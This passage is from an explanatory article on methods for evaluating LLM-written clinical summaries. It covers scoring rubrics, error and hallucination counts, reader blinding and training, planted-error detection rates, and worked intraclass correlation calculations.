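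The nine attributes are cited, accurate, thorough, useful, organized, comprehensible, succinct, synthesized and stigmatizing. Readers score the first eight from 1 to 5. For stigmatizing language they answer yes or no, once for the source notes and once for the summary, so that a phrase copied from the notes isn't counted as one the model introduced. Before scoring "synthesized", readers answer yes or no to whether the notes called for combining facts, and they skip the item if not. Even this yes/no question was hard, and readers answered it unanimously for only 8.5 percent of summaries.

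Three of the attributes correspond to the three qualities. These are their anchors, slightly shortened:

| Score | Accurate (correctness) | Thorough (completeness) | Succinct (conciseness) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Multiple major errors, with facts clearly distorted or made up | More than one pertinent omission | Wordy and repetitive throughout |
| 2 | One major error of that kind | One pertinent omission and several potentially pertinent ones | More than one statement repeats content |
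| 3 | At least one statement in the wrong context, or wrongly specific | One pertinent omission only | One statement repeats content, or several are wordy |
| 4 | A statement doesn't match the source or timing, but the diagnosis and treatment are right | Some potentially pertinent omissions | No repeated wording, but something could be shorter |
| 5 | Every statement traceable to the notes | No omissions of either kind | Fewest words possible, no repetition |

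An omission is "pertinent" if the missing fact would make the recipient do something. For example, leaving out a specialist's recommendation that the family doctor order a bone density scan is a pertinent omission. If the specialist has already ordered the scan, the omission is only potentially pertinent. This definition is a much better guide than "5 = excellent", because two readers who disagree about whether a fact calls for action can expect to settle it.

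The attributes don't match the three qualities exactly. "Succinct" covers wordiness and repetition, but irrelevant facts mostly lower the score for "useful", so conciseness is split between the two items. Bad reasoning, such as linking two true facts incorrectly, lowers the score for "synthesized" and possibly for "accurate". The remaining attributes mostly concern other things that affect how easy a summary is to use, such as whether it is in a sensible order.

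These anchors are in effect rough error counts, and they share some of the weaknesses of counting errors. A summary with one pertinent omission and one potentially pertinent omission falls between 2 and 3. A summary that omits a bone density scan and one that omits a new blood thinner can both get a 3, although the second omission could kill someone. On the "accurate" scale, Summary A from the invented example would score 2 for its ibuprofen error, and so would a summary with a far less harmful fabrication if the reader considered it major.

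To test the instrument, the researchers had seven physicians score summaries of real patients' notes. They generated some with GPT-4o and careful instructions, and others with smaller models told to make mistakes. The scores clearly separated the best summaries from the worst, but the summaries differed so much in quality that any reasonable form should have separated them. A factor analysis, which finds groups of items whose scores rise and fall together, was more informative. "Accurate" formed a factor almost by itself, as did "thorough", while "succinct" was grouped with "organized", "cited" and "useful". Summaries from ordinary use might show a different pattern, since the researchers planted some of the errors in these. The result still supports scoring correctness and completeness separately, because a reader can't infer one score from the other.

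### Counting the errors

In an error count, readers compare a summary with its source notes piece by piece. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025) used this method for 100 emergency visits at the University of California, San Francisco. Two emergency medicine residents checked each summary for three kinds of error in ten areas, such as allergies, test results and the plan. They settled disagreements by discussion, with a senior physician available if needed.

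The researchers called a statement an inaccuracy if it was wrong and the note contained the right information, and a hallucination if the note contained no such information. Both are errors in correctness. An omission was a fact that the reader considered relevant but the summary left out.

| | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries with no errors | 33% | 10% |
| With an inaccuracy | 10% | 36% |
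| With a hallucination | 42% | 64% |
| With an omission | 47% | 50% |

A third of the summaries had no errors, but the share would have been 47 percent without two kinds of error. First, GPT-4 guessed 15 times to fill gaps left when the university removed identifying details from the notes, evidently along with some clinical words. Second, it added follow-up appointments and advice on when to return to hospital that weren't in the note, though these were often appropriate for the patient.

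The redacted words were an artifact of the study, so excluding those errors is reasonable. I would be less forgiving of the invented advice, because the record would then include a warning that the patient may never have received. The study also had no physician-written summaries for comparison, so it can't show whether 33 or 47 percent is better or worse than usual.

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, scored errors sentence by sentence. They ran 18 experiments on consultation transcripts, most with different prompts or ways of using GPT-4, and each experiment produced 25 notes. Two doctors from a group of 50 checked each note, and a senior clinician resolved disagreements. The doctors marked a sentence in the note as a hallucination if the transcript didn't support it, and a sentence in the transcript as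 omitted if it was clinically relevant and missing from the note. An error was "major" if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

The readers found hallucinations in 191 of 12,999 note sentences (1.47 percent) and omissions in 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45 percent). Omissions were more common, but 44 percent of hallucinations were major, compared with 16.7 percent of omissions. Of the hallucinations, 43 percent were fabrications and 30 percent were negations, in which the note denied something important that had come up in the consultation. The rest mixed up contexts or claimed a cause that nobody had mentioned.

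The 1.47 percent is a share of sentences, while the 42 percent from San Francisco is a share of summaries, and this difference accounts for almost all of the nearly thirtyfold gap between them. Counted per document, the rates are similar. The 191 hallucinated sentences in 450 notes come to 0.42 per note, and the categories that Williams and colleagues list add up to 48 hallucinations in 100 GPT-4 summaries, or 0.48 per summary. The tasks and definitions differed, so the similarity may be a coincidence. Khoruzhaya and colleagues note that published hallucination rates range from 1.47 to 61.6 percent, but that range means little unless every rate has the same unit.

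The omission rate's denominator also makes the result look better. The 49,590 sentences from consultation transcripts include greetings, repetition and small talk that no good note would contain. The share of *important* sentences omitted must be higher than 3.45 percent, but the published figures don't show how much higher.

The overall rates also don't describe any particular product, because they combine good and bad versions. The method was most useful for comparing those versions. Having GPT-4 extract a list of facts before writing the note produced 25 major hallucinations in 25 notes, compared with 4 for an earlier prompt. In another series of experiments, better instructions reduced major omissions from 61 to none. An average rating might have shown that one version was better, but not that it had eliminated major omissions.

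Asgari and colleagues all worked for Tortus AI, and the experiments began with prompts from its product. They report that their best versions made fewer errors than humans do, citing an earlier study that found one error and four omissions per human-written note. This comparison favors the model because it counts only the model's major errors, while the human figure apparently includes minor ones. One of their two best versions had 84 omissions of any kind in 25 notes, or about 3.4 per note, which is close to the human figure of four. In one of the experiments, notes written by their own clinicians contained slightly more hallucinations than the model's but fewer omissions.

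Neither of these studies measured conciseness, either. Error counts usually cover completeness and correctness, so a researcher who also wants to measure conciseness has to count unnecessary statements or have readers rate it.

### How a grave error disappears in an average

An average correctness score can hide an error that most hospitals would investigate. If readers give 99 summaries a 5 and one summary a 1 because it lists the wrong blood type, the average is 4.96. A set with 96 fives and 4 fours, where every four is for a trivial slip, has the same average, but most hospitals would accept it.

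A study of handoff notes, which emergency doctors write when they transfer a patient to a hospital ward, tried to deal with this by scoring safety separately. Hartman, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, trained Llama 2, an open model of the time, to write the notes. Three emergency physicians each rated 50 of these notes and 50 written by physicians, giving 150 ratings of each kind. They first scored completeness, correctness, readability, usefulness and "curation" from 1 to 5. Then they rated the danger to the patient if nobody checked the note, from 1 for life-threatening to 5 for no identified risk.

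The model's notes scored a little lower than the physicians' on every quality. For usefulness, they averaged 4.04, against 4.36 for the physicians' notes. The physicians had agreed that a 3 was good enough for a draft that a doctor would edit. Of the 150 ratings of the model's notes, 12 fell below 3, against 5 for the physicians' notes. This is a good use of absolute ratings because the researchers fixed the standard before they saw the results.

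The safety ratings showed risks in the model's notes that the quality scores had missed. No reader gave a model's note less than 3 for correctness, and the average was 4.52. But on the safety scale, 11 of the 150 ratings for faulty logic were a 2, which Hartman and colleagues describe as a potentially significant risk. Missing information led to another 13 ratings of 2, although the reported average safety score for completeness was 4.20 (the published counts give 4.10). The physicians' notes received no 2s for either problem, and no reader rated any note life-threatening.

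Averaging can hide a serious error even on a safety scale. The safety ratings for hallucinations were 145 fives and five fours, which average 4.967. If they had been 149 fives and a single 1, for one life-threatening invention, the average would have been 4.973, a higher score for a more dangerous set of notes.

The results were similar in San Francisco, where a senior physician rated the potential harm of each GPT-4 error from 0 to 7. The average was 0.57, and hallucinations had a lower average than omissions or inaccuracies. But the most dangerous error, with a score of 6, was a hallucination. The patient had a migraine, and GPT-4 filled a redacted gap with a diagnosis of vertigo that was probably due to a stroke. Two omissions scored 4, including one where GPT-4 didn't mention that staff had activated the hospital's emergency response for strokes. The researchers describe these errors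 individually, which is more informative than an average because readers can judge each case for themselves.

Asgari and colleagues borrowed a different solution from the safety rules for medical devices. They estimated how likely each kind of error was and how bad its consequences could be, then used a grid to turn the two estimates into a risk rating. Likelihood ranged from under 1 percent to over 90 percent, and consequences ranged from inconvenience to the death of several patients. A rare but deadly error therefore gets its own rating instead of being averaged with harmless sentences. The method's weakness is that the consequences are guesses, made in this case by employees of the company.

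### What averaging assumes

The points on these scales are ordered categories. A 4 is better than a 3, but the step from 3 to 4 may not be the same size as the step from 1 to 2. Averaging the scores treats these steps as equal. On the handoff study's safety scale, an average gives a move from "life-threatening" to the next level the same weight as a move from a very mild risk to none.

The assumption can determine which summary scores higher. Suppose three readers find the model's summary slightly better and a fourth finds the physician's significantly better. If "slightly" is worth 5 points and "significantly" is worth 10, the average favors the model by 1.25 points. If "significantly" is worth 20, the average favors the physician by 1.25 points. The readers' answers are the same in both cases, and we can't determine which value is right from the wording of the form.

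Medians avoid the arithmetic of averaging but can hide even more, since almost half of the scores could be very low without changing the median. In the Dutch study, the median correctness score was 5 for both versions. This is partly a ceiling effect, in which nearly all scores are at the top of the scale, leaving little variation to measure. Researchers can still use averages as a quick overview if they also publish how many summaries received each score, as Hartman and colleagues did. They should also check whether the result holds when they assign a few other values to the categories.

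For most studies, I think readers should rate both summaries in a pair on separate anchored scales for completeness, correctness and conciseness, then describe the worst error in each summary and the harm it could do. The difference between the ratings shows which summary is better, and a threshold set in advance shows whether either is good enough. Asking readers whether they would rely on each summary also helps. When Mehri and colleagues did this, both readers rejected 9 of the model's 292 summaries and none of the physicians'.

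## Who should the readers be, and what should they see?

A carefully worded scoring form still gives misleading results if readers can tell who wrote each summary or lack the notes they need to check it. Study teams have to deal with these problems before scoring begins, starting with the choice of patients.

### Which cases to include

Researchers who pick cases by hand may unintentionally favor records that suit their model. Random selection prevents this, but only among eligible cases. For *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries*, researchers in San Francisco drew 100 hospital stays at random from those that lasted three to six days, involved only the general medicine service and had notes short enough for the model to process. About 4 percent of the stays in the database qualified (6,189 of 145,501). The results don't cover a three-week stay involving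 several specialties, which is probably where a doctor would most want help.

Random samples also contain few rare problems. Golchini and colleagues, who studied one-sentence summaries in a San Francisco emergency department, kept every complaint that occurred fewer than ten times, such as rash or blood in the urine. They sampled common complaints like chest pain in proportion to their frequency. This tests a wider range of complaints, but the average score no longer reflects the department's usual mix unless the researchers reweight it.

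For *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*, a clinical team in London chose 52 hospital stays by hand to vary the specialty, complexity, length and patient background. The researchers used 43 to develop their prompts and kept nine for the test. Choosing cases by hand makes sense for development because it lets researchers try the prompts on many kinds of problem, but it makes it hard to tell whether the nine test cases are typical.

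To check for selection bias, researchers can compare the chosen patients with the other eligible ones on age, length of stay and amount of text. They should do the same for cases that drop out later. Golchini and colleagues drew 300 emergency visits, but their readers completed only 111. A shortfall like this causes little bias if the unread cases are a random subset, but if readers put off the longest records, the completed cases will be easier than the original sample.

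### Which source notes to show

A reader without the source notes can judge only whether a summary sounds plausible, which favors fluent writing. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, one AI summary of a simulated record included a decision to increase a patient's diabetes medication "due to worsening control". A reader with the full record saw that the dose had gone up because the patient tolerated the starting dose, and that the blood test for diabetes control hadn't been repeated yet. Doctors often increase the drug for the reason the summary gave, so a reader who saw only the summary would have had no reason to doubt it.

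Studies usually show readers exactly the notes that the model received. In the discharge summary study, these were all the notes from the stay except those about the discharge itself, and readers checked both the model's summary and the physician's against them.

Researchers can test whether the notes were adequate by asking readers to point to the passage that contradicts each statement they mark as wrong. If a reader marked a statement as wrong only because the notes don't mention it, someone with access to the complete record should check the statement, because the summary may be right and the notes incomplete.

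### What to compare the summary with

This problem is serious in the emergency study by Golchini and colleagues. GPT-4o wrote its one-sentence summaries from the patient's main complaint and notes from an earlier hospital admission. The physicians had written theirs during the emergency visit, after talking to the patient and seeing how ill they were. Twenty-one emergency physicians then judged both versions against the older notes, with one reader per case.

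As in the Stanford study, readers who see only the notes can't tell whether a statement that appears in a physician's summary but not in the notes is fabricated or is something true that the physician knew from elsewhere. GPT-4o's summaries don't have this ambiguity, because GPT-4o had no information that the readers lacked.

These are the average ratings for the 99 visits in the final analysis, on a scale from 1 to 5:

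| Quality | GPT-4o | Physician | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.18 | 3.40 | 0.78 (0.50 to 1.07) |
| Completeness | 3.69 | 3.25 | 0.44 (0.14 to 0.74) |
| Clinical utility | 3.88 | 3.21 | 0.67 (0.35 to 0.99) |

The gap is widest for accuracy, where missing bedside information would count most against the physicians. Some of the readers' comments fit this explanation. One preferred GPT-4o's version because it "does not have invented PMH" (past medical history), and another rejected a summary because "she's not actually on oxygen". Both readers may have been right, but a patient can tell a doctor about an illness that isn't in last year's notes, and someone who left the hospital without oxygen may need it when they return.

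The missing information didn't always count against the physicians. One reader preferred a physician's summary because it mentioned unstable vital signs, which the older notes probably couldn't have confirmed. The readers' overall preferences were also closer than their ratings. They preferred GPT-4o's version in 50 cases and the physician's in 38, with 11 ties. Excluding ties, they chose GPT-4o's version 56.8 percent of the time, with a confidence interval from 46.4 to 66.7 percent, which is compatible with no difference in preference.

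To make the comparison fairer, Golchini and colleagues excluded 12 of the 111 completed cases because the physician's summary gave a different main complaint from the one GPT-4o had received. That removes the most obvious mismatches, but a physician can know things that aren't in the notes even when the complaint is the same. The researchers say their figures are likely upper bounds on the model's true advantage.

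In the discharge summary study, readers found slightly more hallucinations in the physicians' summaries than in the model's (0.31 against 0.23 per summary), but the difference wasn't significant. Here too, some of the physicians' "hallucinations" may have been things they knew but hadn't yet written down.

One remedy is to have doctors write the comparison summaries from the same notes as the model. This happens automatically with simulated records, since there is no patient to meet. But doctors who write for a study may take more care than they would at the end of a night shift, so the model is compared with better summaries than it would be on the ward. Another remedy is to give readers the notes from the visit. An easier one is to split the correctness question, so that readers can answer either "the notes contradict this" or "the notes don't mention this". If the model's advantage comes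 almost entirely from the second answer, that advantage may only reflect what the readers couldn't see.

### Hiding the author

Doctors who distrust AI may search its summaries for mistakes, while enthusiasts may overlook them. Blinding is meant to prevent both. In the discharge summary study, the blinded readers had no significant overall preference between GPT-4 Turbo's summaries and those of physicians, but they did see differences:

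| | GPT-4 Turbo | Physician |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality (1 to 5) | 3.67 | 3.77 |
| Comprehensiveness (1 to 5) | 3.72 | 4.13 |
| Concision (1 to 5) | 4.01 | 3.70 |
| Coherence (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 4.01 |
| Errors per summary | 2.91 | 1.82 |
| Overall potential for harm (0 to 7) | 0.84 | 0.36 |

Every difference except overall quality was significant. Errors in the two kinds of summary were about equally dangerous on average, so the model's overall harm score may be higher only because its summaries contained more errors.

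The blinding probably wasn't perfect. The physicians used more abbreviations, and their summaries contained more gaps where the university had removed identifying details. A reader who noticed either pattern could have used it to tell which later summaries physicians had written.

Golchini and colleagues found a similar clue in a pilot test. GPT-4o used standard abbreviations inconsistently and sometimes spelled out terms that an emergency doctor would shorten, such as "shortness of breath" (SOB). Adding a guide to medical abbreviations to the prompt made the author harder to identify, but it also changed the system being tested, so the results apply to GPT-4o with the guide. Standardizing fonts, headings and punctuation is safer because it doesn't change the words. Researchers shouldn't trim a long summary to match a short one, since readers are supposed to judge length too.

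The simplest check on blinding is to ask readers, after they have scored each summary, who wrote it and how sure they are. If they guess at random between two authors for 100 pairs, they will get between 40 and 60 right about 96 percent of the time. Eighty correct guesses would suggest that something revealed the author.

The readers may have guessed from quality alone, though. Readers who expect language models to invent things will attribute invented facts to the model, as one reader in the Stanford study did with an expert's mistake. If the model really does invent more, these readers will guess well without any clue from the style. Researchers can separate the two explanations by giving the summaries to a few doctors who haven't seen the source notes. These doctors can't check many facts, so if they also guess well, they are probably recognizing the style.

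Readers who recognize whether a doctor or an AI wrote a summary may still score it the same way. To measure how much the author's identity affects scores, researchers can run a small side experiment in which some readers see a summary labelled as a doctor's and others see the same text labelled as AI. Any average difference in scores must then come from the label or from differences between the two groups, which random assignment keeps small.

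The order of the summaries can also affect their scores. Readers know the case better by the time they reach the second summary, so they may spot more of its omissions. If whichever summary comes first gains half a point, a model that comes first in 60 of 100 pairs gains an average of 0.1 points over the physician. With 50 pairs each way, the effect cancels out. Researchers should randomize or balance the order, then compare the scores of first and second summaries to measure the effect. Shuffling the cases separately for each reader also prevents the same cases from always coming last, when readers are tired.

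### Which doctors to ask

*Comparison of AI-generated radiology impressions* (Phadke, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of readers can matter. The study compared three versions of the impression for each of 200 CT reports from a cancer center in Florida. A radiologist wrote the original. The second version came from a model that the company Rad AI had trained on two to five years of reports by the same radiologists. GPT-4.1, a general-purpose OpenAI model, wrote the third from detailed instructions without examples.

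Ten clinicians judged the impressions without being told the source. Four were the original radiologists, who each read 50 of their own cases at least six months later so that they would be less likely to remember them. Three other radiologists and three oncologists each read 80 cases. The researchers published the differences between the versions' shares of the vote, and these are the shares calculated from them, on the assumption that readers chose one favorite per case:

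| Readers | Original | Rad AI | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original radiologists | 52.5% | 43.5% | 4.0% |
| Independent radiologists | 42.5% | 43.8% | 13.8% |
| Oncologists | 30.4% | 35.8% | 33.8% |

The original radiologists almost never chose GPT-4.1's impressions, while the oncologists had no significant preference. Length explains much of the disagreement. GPT-4.1's impressions averaged 75 words, compared with 41 for the original impressions and 34 for Rad AI's. Both groups of radiologists gave GPT-4.1's impressions about 1.3 out of 3 for conciseness and the other versions at least 2.7. The oncologists, who were asked different questions, found GPT-4.1's impressions slightly clearer than the others and equally useful.

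The radiologists' ratings alone would have been a reason not to use GPT-4.1, but the oncologists saw little difference between the three. Oncologists act on these reports, so their view of what is useful should count heavily. They are less well placed to judge whether an impression accurately reflects the findings, and Phadke and colleagues had only radiologists rate correctness.

The original radiologists also chose their own versions about ten percentage points more often than the independent radiologists chose them. They may have recognized their own writing, or simply preferred impressions written in their style. Either way, doctors shouldn't be the only judges of their own work. Comparing their choices with those of independent readers, as this study did, is a good check.

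These results come from a small group at one hospital, and Rad AI funded the research and employed several of the researchers. The blinding was also weak for GPT-4.1, whose impressions listed about six items while the others listed three. Readers who noticed the longer lists could pick out GPT-4.1's impressions, although a reader who dislikes long lists would have marked them down even without recognizing their source.

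The discharge summary study divided the work between doctors who write such summaries and doctors who receive them. Fourteen hospitalists searched for errors and rated overall quality. Three primary care physicians and five physicians from skilled nursing facilities, which look after patients who aren't ready to go home, only gave ratings. All three groups found the model's summaries less comprehensive. Both groups of recipients found them more concise, with average scores of 3.51 against 3.07 in primary care and 4.18 against 3.62 in nursing facilities. This division makes sense because doctors who know hospital notes well do the slow checking, while the recipients' ratings still show what they want.

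Seniority may matter less than specialty. In *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument*, five junior physicians (one to five years of experience after medical training) scored summaries using the PDSQI-9 form, and two senior physicians (at least ten years) scored some of the same summaries. The two groups' scores did not differ significantly on 48 summaries. With so few senior readers, the study could have missed a real difference, but the result is encouraging for teams that can't get many hours from senior staff.

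### Training the readers

Untrained readers may interpret the same form differently, or become stricter as they learn what to look for, so that early and late cases get different scores. The PDSQI-9 researchers trained their readers in several steps:

1. Three senior physicians scored three example cases, which became the reference for everyone else.
2. The readers went through these cases in a live session. They also received a guide to biased and stigmatizing language in medical records.
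3. On practice days, they asked questions and raised disagreements.
4. Each reader scored three more cases alone.
5. The researchers established that the readers agreed before letting them start on the full set.

The fourth step matters because people can seem to follow a training session without understanding the form. Three cases are enough to catch a reader who has misread a definition, but too few to estimate agreement precisely. The San Francisco discharge summary study also tested its readers beforehand, using two practice cases in classifying errors. Eight readers did badly enough to need retraining, which suggests that "inaccuracy", "omission" and "hallucination" are harder to tell apart than they look.

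Phadke and colleagues deliberately did not train their readers. They wanted to know what different clinicians think, and worried that instructions would push them toward the researchers' views. That worry is reasonable for questions about preference or usefulness. If trainers teach readers that short impressions are better, the readers will agree with each other and the study will mostly measure the training. Training carries much less risk when readers judge correctness. Whether a wrong date counts as an error shouldn't depend on a reader's taste, and readers who have never seen the definitions will have to invent their own.

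Readers can also drift from the definitions during a long study. Researchers can check this by mixing a few practice cases back in near the end and comparing the new scores with the old ones. Cases discussed in training shouldn't count toward the results.

### How much time to allow

Hurried readers miss errors and omissions, which makes the summaries look better than they are. The junior physicians in the PDSQI-9 study took a median of 10.9 minutes to read a patient's notes and the summary and fill in the form. The notes had a median length of 2,971 words and the summaries 329, so the pace was roughly 300 words a minute, including the scoring, which is quick for dense medical text. The seven readers' scores for thoroughness also varied more when the notes were longer, perhaps because the readers had more chances to overlook different things.

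In the emergency study by Golchini and colleagues, the notes averaged 5,598 words per case. At about 300 words a minute, one case would take nearly 19 minutes to read, and ten would take about three hours. The readers did their cases in their own time and in a single uninterrupted session, so some probably skimmed.

Web-based scoring forms can record how long each case takes. A score given in two minutes for a 5,000-word record is worth checking, as are the scores of a reader who speeds up sharply toward the end. Shorter sessions and paying readers by the hour rather than by the case help reduce rushing.

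A time limit can be useful if the aim is to learn what doctors would notice at work. Small and colleagues gave their residents three minutes to edit each text because they wanted to know how much busy doctors would improve a draft. These edits don't reliably show how many errors the drafts contained, because three minutes is too short to find them all. Researchers who want to measure both need one group of readers with a time limit and another without.

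### Planting errors to test the readers

If readers report no errors, the summaries may be accurate or the readers may not be checking carefully. Researchers can find out which by planting errors. They carefully check a set of summaries, change a fact in some of them, such as "stop ibuprofen" to "continue ibuprofen", and keep a list of the changes. They then ask readers to mark every error they find in the whole set, with altered and unaltered summaries mixed together. The share of planted errors that readers mark is the detection rate. Errors marked in the unaltered summaries are mostly false alarms, though some may be real mistakes that the researchers missed.

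The detection rate also helps estimate how many of the ordinary summaries contain errors, including those readers missed. Suppose readers catch 14 of 20 planted errors, or 70 percent, and report errors in 14 of 100 ordinary summaries. If each faulty summary has one error and there are no false alarms, the true number of faulty summaries is probably nearer 20, because 14 is 70 percent of 20. This estimate is rough because it relies on only 20 planted errors. The 95 percent confidence interval for the detection rate runs from 48 to 85 percent, so the true number could be anywhere from about 16 to 29.

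The calculation assumes that planted errors are as hard to spot as natural ones. An obvious error, such as a blood pressure of 900, would test very little. Researchers should copy the kinds of mistakes that models make, place some of them late in the text, and plant them equally in summaries by models and by doctors. If readers catch more of the planted errors in the model's summaries, they may have recognized that a model wrote them and checked them more closely. Researchers must keep the altered summaries out of the quality scores and patients' records.

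Planted errors can also show how far a confident machine leads experts astray. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, the researchers had made 12 wrong. These are the percentages of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

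| Experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestions were correct. When they were wrong, the most experienced radiologists did more than twice as well as the least experienced, but still got over half of the cases wrong. A study that compares junior and senior readers only on good summaries could therefore miss the cases where seniority matters most. Unlike the radiologists, readers of summaries are looking for faults and, if the blinding works, don't know which text came from a machine. Doctors who use an AI tool at work are in much the same position as the radiologists.

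The PDSQI-9 researchers used deliberate errors to test their scoring form. They told models to make mistakes, which leaves the specific errors up to the model, so low scores show only that readers recognized a bad summary. To calculate a detection rate, researchers need a separate list of known errors.

The detection rate can depend heavily on the type of error. Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries*, describes a trial in a pediatric emergency department that compared 59 discharge documents made from standard templates with 58 that a language model had drafted and doctors had reviewed. The errors arose naturally. According to Yesil, the doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts and removed 18 of 22 unsupported additions, but caught only 6 of 22 abbreviations that the model had expanded wrongly. (An invented example of such a mistake is turning "MS" into "multiple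 sclerosis" when the doctor meant mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve.)

Doctors detected 82 percent of the extra claims but only 27 percent of errors such as wrongly expanded abbreviations. Reviewers rated none of the discrepancies in the 117 final records as seriously consequential, so the missed errors were apparently minor in this trial. An extra claim stands out to a doctor who has just seen the child, whereas a wrongly expanded abbreviation can easily look like a fact from the notes. Researchers who planted only extra claims would greatly overestimate how carefully their readers check everything else, so they should plant several kinds of error and publish a separate detection rate for each.

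## What does the intraclass correlation coefficient measure?

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) measures how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the summaries. It has several versions, which give values from 0.62 to 0.96 on the small grid of scores below. A published ICC is therefore hard to interpret unless we know which version the researchers used.

### Splitting up the variation

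Suppose three readers score five summaries for completeness, from 1 to 5:

| | Reader A | Reader B | Reader C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary 1 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4.67 |
| Summary 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4.00 |
| Summary 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3.67 |
| Summary 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2.67 |
| Summary 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.33 |
| Average | 3.60 | 2.80 | 4.00 | 3.47 |

Some of the variation in scores comes from differences between the summaries, since all three readers prefer the first to the last. Some comes from differences between the readers, since Reader B is stricter than the others. The rest comes from neither alone, such as Reader C's unusually high score for summary 2. An analysis of variance measures each of these three parts with a number called a mean square.

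The mean square for summaries is based on how far each summary's average is from the overall average of 3.47. The squares of these five differences are added up and multiplied by 3, because each average stands for three scores, which gives 11.07. Dividing by 4, one less than the number of summaries, gives a mean square of 2.767.

Repeating the same steps with the readers' averages, then multiplying by 5 because each average comes from five scores, gives 3.73. Dividing that by 2, one less than the number of readers, gives a mean square of 1.867.

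The remainder is the part of each score that its row and column averages don't predict. Summary 2 averages 4.00 and Reader C scores 0.53 above the overall average, so the predicted score is 4.53. Reader C actually gave it a 5, which leaves 0.47 unexplained. Squaring each of the fifteen leftovers and adding them gives 0.933, and dividing by 8 (4 × 2) gives 0.117. The remainder contains both a reader's particular opinion of a particular summary and carelessness. To separate the two, readers would have to score the same summaries twice.

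The mean squares for summaries and readers are both slightly inflated, because random disagreement would make the averages differ even if all summaries were equally good and all readers equally strict. Subtracting 0.117 from each removes this inflation. Dividing by the number of scores in each average then gives the variances:

- Summaries: (2.767 − 0.117) / 3 = 0.883
- Readers: (1.867 − 0.117) / 5 = 0.350
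- Remainder: 0.117

The total is 1.350, and the summaries' share of it is 0.883 / 1.350, or 0.65. This is an ICC for absolute agreement, which is high only if readers give the same scores. If a constant difference in strictness doesn't matter, we can leave out the readers' 0.350. The share is then 0.883 / 1.000, or 0.88, which is an ICC for consistency.

Because the ICC is a share, it also depends on how much the summaries differ. If the study had included only the three best summaries, the remainder would have been almost the same (0.111 instead of 0.117). But the ICC for consistency would have fallen from 0.88 to 0.67, and the ICC for agreement from 0.65 to 0.29, because the summaries would have differed less, even though the readers would have been no more careless.

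### The six formulas

*Intraclass Correlations* (Shrout and Fleiss, 1979) gives six formulas that researchers still use. In its notation, n is the number of summaries and k the number of readers, while BMS is the mean square for summaries, JMS for readers (or "judges") and EMS for the remainder. WMS, the mean square within summaries, combines the variation from readers with the remainder. In the example, it is (3.733 + 0.933) / 10, or 0.467.

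| Form | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| ICC(1,1) | (BMS − WMS) / (BMS + (k − 1) × WMS) | 2.300 / 3.700 = 0.62 |
| ICC(2,1) | (BMS − EMS) / (BMS + (k − 1) × EMS + k × (JMS − EMS) / n) | 2.650 / 4.050 = 0.65 |
| ICC(3,1) | (BMS − EMS) / (BMS + (k − 1) × EMS) | 2.650 / 3.000 = 0.88 |
| ICC(1,k) | (BMS − WMS) / BMS | 2.300 / 2.767 = 0.83 |
| ICC(2,k) | (BMS − EMS) / (BMS + (JMS − EMS) / n) | 2.650 / 3.117 = 0.85 |
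| ICC(3,k) | (BMS − EMS) / BMS | 2.650 / 2.767 = 0.96 |

The number before the comma identifies the statistical model. ICC(1) is for studies in which a different set of readers scores each summary, ICC(2) measures agreement and ICC(3) measures consistency. The number after the comma is 1 for the reliability of one reader's score and k for the reliability of the average score of all k readers, so the last three values in the example are ICC(1,3), ICC(2,3) and ICC(3,3).

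The denominator of ICC(2,1), calculated from the grid, is 2.767 + 2 × 0.117 + 3 × (1.867 − 0.117) / 5 = 4.050. The last term, 1.05, lowers the coefficient to account for differences in strictness between readers. ICC(3,1) uses the same formula without that term.

Shrout and Fleiss's example is more extreme. Four judges rated six targets, and the six formulas gave 0.17, 0.29, 0.71, 0.44, 0.62 and 0.91, in the order of the table. A researcher who wanted a high coefficient could report 0.91 without making an arithmetical mistake.

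Anyone who calculates an ICC by hand should check the formula in more than one source. *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research* (Koo and Li, 2016) has a table in which the formula for ICC(1,1) contains k + 1, where Shrout and Fleiss have k − 1. Using k + 1 would change the ICC in the example from 0.62 to 0.50.

### What one strict reader does

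Reader B's low scores cause most of the gap between agreement and consistency in the example. If B had scored every summary one point higher, B's average would have been 3.8, between A's 3.6 and C's 4.0. The mean square for readers would have fallen from 1.867 to 0.200, and the other two mean squares would have stayed the same. ICC(2,1) would have risen from 0.65 to 0.87, while ICC(3,1) would have remained 0.88.

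Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating all three single-reader forms instead of choosing a model in advance. If the values are nearly equal, the readers are about equally strict. If the consistency ICC is clearly higher than the agreement ICC, some readers systematically score higher than others.

The three single-reader ICCs can be nearly equal. In an example from the documentation for Pingouin, a free Python statistics package, four judges scored eight wines, and the single-reader ICCs were 0.728, 0.728 and 0.729. When judges are this similar in strictness, it makes no practical difference which single-reader form the researcher reports.

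A gap between readers' scores doesn't show which reader is right. Reader B may be too harsh, or may be the only one who read the source notes to the end. Researchers should look at the readers' average scores and some of the disputed summaries before deciding that a difference in strictness is harmless.

### Choosing the right form

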